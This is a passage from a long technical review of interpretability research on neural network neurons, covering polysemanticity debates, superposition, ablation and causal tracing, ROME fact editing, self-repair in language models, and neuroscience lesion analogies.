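The first change was to measure the neurons' activations directly. An MLP block computes these activations, then multiplies them by a matrix called the down-projection to get a shorter list of numbers, which it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had treated that shorter list as the neurons, but it has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect small circuits there. Using the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

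The second change was in how researchers find the important neurons. Switching off hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time takes too long, so researchers usually estimate each neuron's effect from a gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change. This estimate can be misleading. Llama's neurons use SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies *x* by σ(*x*), a number between 0 and 1. At *x* = −1.28 the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero, even though changing *x* to 0 would change the result from −0.28 to 0.

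The usual remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs, which is slow and often noisy. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which holds σ(*x*) at its current value, here 0.22, and so treats the curve as a straight line through zero. RelP simplifies the model's other nonlinear steps in a similar way and needs one backward pass through the network instead of ten. They used the simplified model only to choose neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

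With both changes, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect scores, which closed the gap with SAE latents. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error. An SAE never reconstructs a layer exactly, so its circuits have to include the error as an extra part that nobody can interpret.

The team also studied questions that need two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps, including going from a city to its state, and changed the model's answers by steering those neurons.

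These results show that a few neurons can control a narrow behaviour, not that each neuron has one meaning. Agreement in four types of sentence may also be unusually simple. A circuit for a whole task can also hide how much the neurons differ from one example to the next, as a later section describes.

### Cammarata rereads his own evidence

Cammarata made a much more sweeping argument in an October 2026 essay, which challenges evidence he helped produce. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made neuron 4e:55 famous for responding to both cats and cars, and started the OpenAI project that labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. He calls the essay a "working hypothesis".

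His employer, Goodfire, benefits commercially if customers believe that networks can be understood. Contrary Research describes Goodfire's main product, Ember, as a tool that lets developers change a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal "features". This commercial interest gives Goodfire no obvious reason to prefer neurons to features.

Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, describes how Cammarata reinterpreted neuron 4e:55. The training data contained so many cats and dogs that activation maximization tended to add whiskers and fur. His team made the generated images activate the neuron more like real photographs do, and looked at what suppresses it. V shapes activated it, including foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame, the fronts of cars and the spray from fireboats. Round things, such as balls and wheels, suppressed it.

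The flames and the spray are the best evidence for this reading, because neither "cat" nor "car" would predict them. But lists of striking examples have led to many wrong labels in the past. A better test would measure how well V shapes predict the neuron's activation over a whole dataset. The new label also has to account for the cat legs in the original description.

Cammarata's second reinterpretation matters more because it concerns the circuit that gave superposition its name. In the original account, the network spread car information over several dog neurons, and later neurons could recover it from the combination. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to Leiphone, Cammarata's team traced the circuit, switched off parts of it, and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical. The neurons pass this information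 to separate circuits for cars and for dogs. The original team had shown only this one circuit of its kind, and Cammarata knows of no other.

Many neurons still look mixed, and for most of these he proposes an explanation called recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related patterns during training, and then patterns related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone describes an image neuron that started with rapeseed flowers and spread to other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and finally broccoli.

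A finished neuron can look polysemantic under either superposition or recursive generalization, but the two explanations predict different mixtures of concepts. Superposition favours concepts that rarely occur together, since they interfere least, so a researcher who knows one of a neuron's concepts can infer little about the others. Under recursive generalization, each new concept resembles something the neuron already detects.

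The risk is that a few steps of association can connect almost any two things after the fact. Cammarata has watched neurons develop during training, which is the right kind of evidence, but it would be more convincing if someone predicted which related concept a neuron would start responding to next.

### Better architectures, same size

The other main reason for pessimism was that researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames architectural faults that made the later layers overflow, and says weak tools made the result look worse. Engineers have since found ways to help deep layers learn. When he trained a network of the same size on the same data with such improvements, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

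This is hard to explain if the neurons were unreadable because the network had too little room, because the improved network has no more room. But the percentage depends on somebody's judgement of what is easy to interpret, and people have also found convincing patterns in random directions.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. So when there were fewer neurons, each one seems to have represented a broader concept rather than several unrelated ones.

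Leiphone describes a more extreme experiment in which a researcher cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten neurons were readable. One responded to curves and rings that about ten separate detectors had picked out before, and two responded to circles.

This test of superposition is weaker than it looks, because the toy networks stored several features per dimension only when features were rare, and curves are among the most common features in photographs. Squeezing a late layer, where neurons respond to particular breeds and objects, would be a stronger test. The small networks in his other experiment come closer to that.

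Leiphone also reports his finding that SAE latents respond several times more broadly than the original neurons, and suggests that SAEs may have created the features they seemed to discover. That goes too far as a general conclusion, because many latents reappear when researchers retrain an SAE from a different starting point, and very few do when the SAE is trained on a network with random weights. SAEs have also revealed curve detectors in InceptionV1 that researchers can't find by studying one neuron at a time.

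### The neurons of current language models

Neurons in most current language models are slightly more complicated than the ones in earlier sections. Each computes two weighted sums of its input, called the gate and the up value, and combines them:

*a* = SiLU(gate) × up

The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation *a* and adds the result to the residual stream. SiLU never goes below −0.28, so the gate mostly controls whether the neuron fires, and the up value controls the sign. With a gate of 3, up values of 2 and −2 give activations of 5.7 and −5.7.

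Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes neurons look less polysemantic than they would under the older definition. A neuron with one clear meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative used to count as one polysemantic neuron, but now counts as two poles with one meaning each. Separate counting is defensible because the two signs push the model's output in opposite directions, so later layers can distinguish them.

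*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed measurements. The Goodfire team, which includes Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts.

The team traced which earlier components drove each of a neuron's activations and which later ones used its output. They grouped the activations by these causes and effects instead of by topic, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that produced nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The team used random directions as a baseline, as Szegedy and colleagues had in 2013, and accepted that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

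### What counts as one concept

Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers count a neuron's meanings by when it fires or by what it contributes to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that contributes the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in response to a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John".

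This neuron looks polysemantic if you sort its activations by subject, but its effect on the output is simple. Looking at that effect gives a good account of how the model produces the name. Sorting by subject is more useful if you want to detect password cracking, because it shows that the neuron also activates on Bible study and would be a poor detector.

Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, used a version of the Jacobian lens to read what neurons contribute. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. They also found a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which answers a separate worry that each layer might use its own code.

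But readable neurons wouldn't disprove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, and superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. All of Llama's 459,000 MLP neurons write to the same residual stream, which has only 4,096 dimensions. If even a tenth of the neurons represent distinct concepts, the directions they write along must overlap, even if each neuron is easy to read.

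Cammarata's evidence is therefore mainly relevant to whether MLP neurons combine unrelated concepts. It is less relevant to the residual stream, where researchers often train SAEs and nobody expected individual numbers to mean anything.

There is less evidence for the related claim that networks also compute in superposition. *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models* describes a small trained network that recognises valid pairs of first and last names partly in this way, and notes that few concrete examples exist.

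### Whether weak activations matter

Neurons are much easier to describe when they fire strongly. In Cammarata's essay, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Including weak activations lowers the share of neurons with a single function, and he acknowledges that his percentages depend on the cutoff he chooses.

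In the toy models of superposition, many neurons had clean strong activations and mixed weak ones, so both sides would expect strong activations to be readable. The two sides disagree about whether the weak activations do anything important.

Tigges and colleagues tested this by setting all but the strongest activations on each token to zero. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the experts raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

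inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models. This research group allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for instance, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose.

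| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers are compatible with Arora's circuit of 200 neurons because they measure something different. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that determine which of two verb forms the model predicts, and kept the rest at their average values. Preserving everything the model predicts about the next token, with the rest set to zero, takes far more neurons. Together, the results suggest that neurons are more practical for explaining one choice than for explaining a whole prediction.

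inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's headline figure leaves something out. The model has a shared expert that is active on every token, and Goodfire's team didn't remove any of its neurons. Counting those, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons, not 7.8 percent.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are by sending them only certain tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. The group hasn't yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

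None of this shows that the neurons are unreadable, since a model could need 286,000 neurons that each have one clear job. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90 percent figure.

### Neurons that different models share

If a neuron represents something real about the world, we might expect separately trained models to develop the same one. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in pairs of models. They ran about 10 million tokens of text through both language models in a pair and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They call two neurons Rosetta Neurons if each is the other's closest counterpart.

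Across language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta Neurons grew in proportion to *N*<sup>α</sup>, where *N* is a model's total number of neurons and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an α of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has only about 10 times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share of the total falls by nearly four fifths. Vision models followed the same pattern. Untrained networks had few matches and no clear trend, so the matching procedure alone can't explain the result.

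Rosetta Neurons also became more selective as models grew, while other neurons remained less selective. Some Rosetta Neurons specialised in fields such as code, and researchers could use their activations to pick out code from mixed training data almost perfectly.

Dravid and colleagues explain this with superposition. In their mathematical model, a network has a limited number of neurons for representing features. The most important features each have their own neuron, so they look alike in every network, while the rest share neurons in combinations that differ between networks. If this is right, larger networks have more readable neurons but also a growing majority of neurons that mix features, which conflicts with Cammarata's view.

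His account offers another explanation for the shrinking share. If larger models divide concepts more finely, two models may divide them differently, so their neurons could be readable without matching. It is less clear why those neurons would also be less selective. Comparing how well people or models can describe matched and unmatched neurons would help decide between the two explanations.

### Whether a description predicts behaviour

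Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in three ways. In the first test, a language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was 95 percent accurate at telling passages that made the neuron fire from random text.

Using random text for comparison makes this test fairly easy. Even GPT-4's inaccurate label, "four-digit years", would do well, because most random passages contain no such years. Passages that nearly fit the label would make the test harder.

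The second test is more informative. The team switched a neuron off, then substituted activations that a language model had predicted, token by token, from the neuron's description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. The older scoring method only checked whether predicted activations rose and fell with the real ones, while this test also measures whether the errors affect the model's output.

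In the third test, a language model used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions include what drives the neurons, but it can't show whether the neurons also respond to other things.

Neuroscience shows why impressive results need good controls. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions because the researchers deliberately didn't correct for making so many comparisons. Méloux and colleagues point out that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

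The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that people wanted interpretability largely to anticipate bad behaviour in new situations. A small average loss on ordinary text could hide a large effect on rare inputs, which may be the ones that matter for safety.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE latents had also done worse than a trained probe on a similar task. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

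Other critics objected more to the conclusions people drew from the essay than to particular measurements. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes three responses. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

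Hilton's objection could hold even if most neurons are readable. Someone could accurately label every neuron in Llama and still not know how thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

### How much of the old assumption returns

The recent work revives a limited version of the claim that a neuron responds to one concept. In this version, a neuron's strong activations usually correspond to one main concept and perhaps a few related ones.

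A concept can be readable from a single neuron without depending on that neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. Facts can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable one neuron at a time. This is closer to Horace Barlow's 1972 proposal that several meaningful cells are active for each percept than to the idea of a grandmother cell.

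Neuroscientists have begun to describe single brain cells with tools from interpretability. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied 438 macaque cells in V1, the first area of the visual cortex, and 205 in V4, a later area. They used "digital twins", neural networks trained to predict each cell's response to an image, so they could test 1.2 million photographs instead of the hundreds or thousands in a typical experiment.

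For each cell, a language model turned captions of the 15 most activating photographs into a short description, and an image generator made new pictures from it. In V4, these pictures drove 96 percent of cells above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, while random photographs did so for about 10 percent. Descriptions of what suppresses a cell worked at least as well in V4 but much less well in V1, where the relevant patterns may be hard to put into words. All of these responses were predicted by the digital twins, not recorded from the monkeys.

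## Locating a function by damaging the network

A neuron's responses show what it detects, but not what the system would lose without it. Neuroscientists have long studied damaged brains to find that out. Interpretability researchers adopted the method, often along with the assumption that each function depends on an identifiable place.

### What a lesion can show

The classic case is Louis Victor Leborgne, who suddenly lost his speech. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* recounts that he entered a hospital in 1839 and lived there for 21 years before the surgeon Paul Broca saw him. Leborgne understood what people said but could only say "tan". After he died, Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe. According to *An Atypical Presentation of Motor Aphasia*, Broca autopsied 12 more patients and concluded that speech depends on one part of that lobe, now called Broca's area.

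When damage to an area impairs one function but not another, neuroscientists call it a dissociation. In a double dissociation, damage to a different area impairs the second function but not the first. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, describe a double dissociation as stronger evidence. A single dissociation may only show that one task is harder. If speaking is harder than understanding, damage almost anywhere might affect speech first. A patient who speaks fluently but understands little makes that explanation much less likely.

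But even a double dissociation doesn't show that the damaged tissue performs the function, because damage can also cut nerve fibres passing through it. When surgeons used suction to remove monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes, the monkeys struggled to relearn which choices earned a reward. When researchers later destroyed the cells there with a toxin that spares passing fibres, monkeys relearned normally. Removing a small strip of tissue to cut the fibres was enough to impair relearning again.

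Broca may have made a similar mistake. In *Reply*, Lorca-Puls, Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues (2021) describe their study of 134 people with left frontal lobe strokes. Damage to Broca's area didn't contribute to long-term speech problems, but damage to nearby white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions, did. This doesn't prove that Broca's area is irrelevant to speech in a healthy brain, since the patients' brains had had time to reorganise.

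### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience's methods to a processor that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I. In a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors, they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, would still start.

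Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 affected some games but not others. If removing one transistor stops only *Donkey Kong* and removing another stops only *Space Invaders*, the two form a double dissociation, and a researcher might report a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

Jonas and Kording call this kind of conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, and disabling a transistor stops any game that can't start without its circuit. The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game needed, but not what any transistor did or how the circuits worked together. The groupings would probably change with a different set of games.

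Part of the problem was that a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. The test was also crude, because disabling a transistor that a game needs only after it has started would seem to have no effect.

The chip example is a good warning against inferring a part's function from the damage its loss causes, but it is less helpful for interpreting lesions that have no effect. The ablation experiments on image classifiers showed that trained networks often keep working after losing a neuron, possibly because other neurons do the same job.

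### Following a fact through a language model

In a neural network, researchers can damage the input and then repair one part at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used this method, called causal tracing, to find out where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", it works like this:

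1. **Clean run.** Run the prompt normally, save every activation and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so that the model loses information about the subject. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. **Restored run.** Repeat the corrupted run, but replace the activation at one token and one layer with its saved value. Let the later layers run as usual, and record the probability again.

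The total effect (TE) is how much probability the noise removed, and the indirect effect (IE) is how much the restored activation brought back:

TE = *P*<sub>clean</sub> − *P*<sub>corrupted</sub>

IE = *P*<sub>restored</sub> − *P*<sub>corrupted</sub>

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from another model, GPT-J, in which noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.401, the indirect effect would be 0.4, or about 43 percent of the total effect.

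Ablation and causal tracing can give different results for the same part of a network, because ablation tests whether the part is necessary for the answer, while causal tracing tests whether restoring it is enough to recover the answer.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt recovered much of this loss, which isn't surprising because the model is about to answer. But so did restoring activations in the middle layers at the last token of the subject (the end of "Needle"). Restoring a single activation there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points.

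Most of this effect came from MLP blocks. Restoring their contributions at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When the team held the MLP blocks at their corrupted values, restoring activations in the lowest layers no longer helped. This suggests that the middle MLP blocks have to process the subject before the model can recall the fact.

Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks look up facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. To test this, they built an editing method called ROME. It treats one of an MLP block's weight matrices, *W*, as a memory that turns a key (the activations for "Space Needle") into a value (information about it). To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME finds a value *v* that produces this answer and changes the matrix so that the key *k* retrieves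 it:

*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + Λ(*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*)<sup>T</sup>, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*)<sup>T</sup>*k*)

Multiplying *W*<sub>new</sub> by *k* gives exactly *v*. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and including it keeps changes to other memories small.

On a standard set of edits, ROME made the model give the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer achieved 99.6 percent, so success at inserting a fact is little evidence of where the model stored the old one. According to Meng and colleagues, ROME's advantage was that its edits also worked on rephrased prompts without changing the model's answers about other subjects.

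Researchers still use tracing to decide where to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing on Gemma-2-2B and chose layers 3 to 10, though it also compared how well edits worked in eight ranges of layers.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing identifies the best place to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly, traced each one, and used ROME to edit various layers so that the model would give a false answer instead. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. An edit that raised this probability from 0.2 to 0.9 would score 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

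If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, and a fact is best edited where it is stored, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

| Information used to predict the success of an edit | Variance explained |
|---|---|
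| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures probably make tracing look a little worse than it is. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Knowing the layer may have helped predict the score mainly by identifying edits to the last layer.

But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing explained at most an extra 3.2 percent of the variance. It explained the most when the task closely copied the tracing experiment by requiring the edited model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject.

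ROME can work even if tracing is a poor guide to where to use it, because tracing finds activations that carry a fact, while an edit only needs weights that can change the answer. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so one layer can outweigh several others. If layers 5, 6 and 7 each add 1 to the score for "Seattle", an edit that makes layer 12 add 5 to the score for "Paris" will change the answer without changing the layers that supplied the original fact.

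Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had conjectured much the same about the middle layers. If they are right, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact but doesn't show that it held the original one. Hase and colleagues still find it puzzling that so many layers could store the same fact, because rearranging a transformer's layers usually does a lot of damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters.

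Averages also made facts look more localized than they were. ROME and its successor, MEMIT, edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many individual facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Tracing was more useful for choosing the token. It highlighted the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

### Networks that compensate for damage

Ablation can also mislead because the rest of the network may adjust to the damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its output raises the score of the model's preferred next token while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is how much that score falls when researchers replace the layer's output with one from another prompt and let later layers adjust.

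The total effect should usually be at least as large as the direct effect, since later layers also lose information they might need, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. In one example, when the team removed the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. In the middle layers, changes like this made up for about 70 percent of the loss.

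Some of this compensation came from late MLP blocks rather than from a backup taking over. These blocks normally lower the score of the leading token, and they lowered it less after the ablation. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to a score and a later MLP block responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the attention layer also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The layer looks less important than its direct effect suggests, even though nothing has replaced it.

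Corrections like this are common in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers in five of seven model families partly reverse the previous layer's output. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern emerged during training, and changing the strength of one layer's output changed how strongly the next layer opposed it.

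Some apparent repair may therefore occur because a correction is no longer needed and so doesn't happen. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found compensation in GPT-2, where this pattern was missing.

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads while models processed ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and removing the head raised the correct token's score.

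Part of the effect came from rescaling. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number that reflects the stream's overall size. Removing a useful head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream ends up larger. By a rough estimate, this alone made up for about 30 percent of the removed head's direct effect.

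It isn't clear why training would produce backups for damage that never happens in normal use. McGrath and colleagues saw the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, so the effect can occur without dropout training the network to cope with missing units, which had been one suggested explanation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer may refine a running estimate. If one head doesn't make its usual correction, the signal that the correction is needed remains, and a later head can make it instead. However, some heads with basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

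Hu and colleagues compare self-repair to a puzzle from songbird research. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, 2015) temporarily silenced a brain region called Nif in zebra finches, and the birds' songs broke down into something like the babbling of young birds. But when the team destroyed Nif permanently, the birds sang normally when they resumed singing two days later.

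Nif sends signals to another region, HVC, which controls the timing of the song. Recordings showed that HVC's activity changed sharply after a lesion to Nif. The activity and the song both recovered over the next few days, without the birds needing to practise. Silencing Nif had apparently disrupted the song because HVC lost its usual input, not because Nif itself was essential for singing.

Silencing Nif made it look more important than it was, while self-repair makes an attention head look less important than it is. A language model compensates within a single run, without the recovery time the birds needed. But ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance, especially when researchers set activations to zero and put the network into a state that no real input would produce. Ablation is closer to temporary silencing than to a permanent lesion, since the rest of the network hasn't been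 trained to adjust to the loss. To imitate the birds' recovery, researchers would have to remove the part and then retrain the network.

Rushing and Nanda think that partial self-repair is a manageable problem for finding circuits. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out despite it, and mistakes are most likely in borderline cases. Complete self-repair is more serious because it can hide an important part.

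### Two parts that cover for each other

Suppose two neurons, A and B, both respond to the Space Needle, and the model answers "Seattle" if their activations add up to at least 1. In one network, they are duplicates, each with an activation of 1. In another, B is a backup that becomes active only if A is silent.

| Neurons removed | Total with duplicates | Total with a backup | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
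| None | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Seattle |
| A | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Seattle |
| B | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Seattle |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | Something else |

In both networks, someone who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Removing both destroys the model's ability to answer.

Causal tracing would do better with the duplicates. If noise silenced both neurons, restoring either one would bring back "Seattle", so tracing would identify both. But it would miss the backup, because B's activation was zero in the clean run and restoring that value would change nothing.

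Researchers could remove neurons in pairs, but the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion pairs. Groups of three or more neurons might also compensate for one another when some are removed.

Bell and Bultitude describe an example in monkeys. Destroying either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, two regions that help control eye movements, causes only brief problems, while destroying both causes lasting ones. But the regions aren't simply duplicates. When researchers temporarily silenced the colliculus, stimulating the frontal eye field failed to move the eyes in about half of cases, so the surviving region apparently needs time to take over.

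Removing two parts at once can make them seem redundant when they aren't. In one experiment, monkeys had only mild trouble recognising objects after losing either the amygdala or the hippocampus, but serious trouble after losing both, so each structure seemed able to compensate for the loss of the other. But surgeons had damaged the surrounding cortex to reach them. When researchers later destroyed both structures with a toxin that spared the cortex, the monkeys had no trouble recognising objects.

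Removing two neurons from a network doesn't damage the ones around them in this way, but it can still disrupt later layers, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of removing random neurons.

### Neurons for facts and hallucinations

Damai Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022 that small sets of "knowledge neurons" in a language model's MLP blocks express particular facts. As Hase and colleagues describe, Dai's team tested this by strengthening or suppressing the neurons and measuring whether the model expressed the fact more or less strongly. This is evidence that the neurons influence the answer, but the fact could also be stored elsewhere, and changing other neurons might work just as well.

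In 2024 Niu and colleagues questioned whether such interventions locate knowledge or work through more diffuse mechanisms, according to *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026). That paper examines a newer claim of this kind, that a tiny fraction of a model's neurons both detects hallucinations (made-up content) and helps cause them.

They asked two related models, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, thousands of questions ten times each and kept the questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. They then trained a classifier on the activity of 348,160 MLP neurons to tell the two groups apart. The classifier had an L1 penalty, which penalizes the total size of its weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. They counted any neuron with a nonzero weight as a hallucination neuron.

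In Gemma, this selected only four to nine neurons for each of three sets of questions. The researchers measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random hallucination above a random correct answer, which is 0.5 for guessing. The classifiers scored 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions from web searches, so detection replicated, though only weakly for the web questions.

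But an L1 penalty is a poor way to find out whether those neurons are special. If two neurons always have the same activation, giving one a weight of 1 and the other 0 incurs the same penalty as giving both 0.5. The classifier may end up using only one of them, and its weights wouldn't show that the other was just as good. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, would favour using both, because 0.25 + 0.25 is less than 1.

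Cavus and colleagues therefore proposed five tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the selected neurons closely resemble others? | 19 of 22 in Gemma had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one unselected neuron |
| Does resampling the training data give the same neurons? | Average overlap of 0.45 to 0.69, where 1 means identical sets |
| Does an L2 penalty favour the same neurons? | 0 to 25 percent overlap |
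| Does changing them matter more than changing random neurons in the same layers? | Yes, but the effects were small |
| Do the same neurons appear for other questions and models? | Some did, but none appeared for all three sets of questions |

The fourth result is weaker than the team's description suggests. Suppressing the selected neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, but suppressing random ones lowered it to 48.2 percent. The drop is also odd, because if the selected neurons cause hallucinations, suppressing them should make the model more accurate. Doubling their activations lowered accuracy slightly too, to 49.0 percent. The classifier could give neurons positive or negative weights, so the selected group may have mixed neurons that signal hallucinations with ones that signal correct answers. The team also didn't check whether the changes made the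 model worse at everything.

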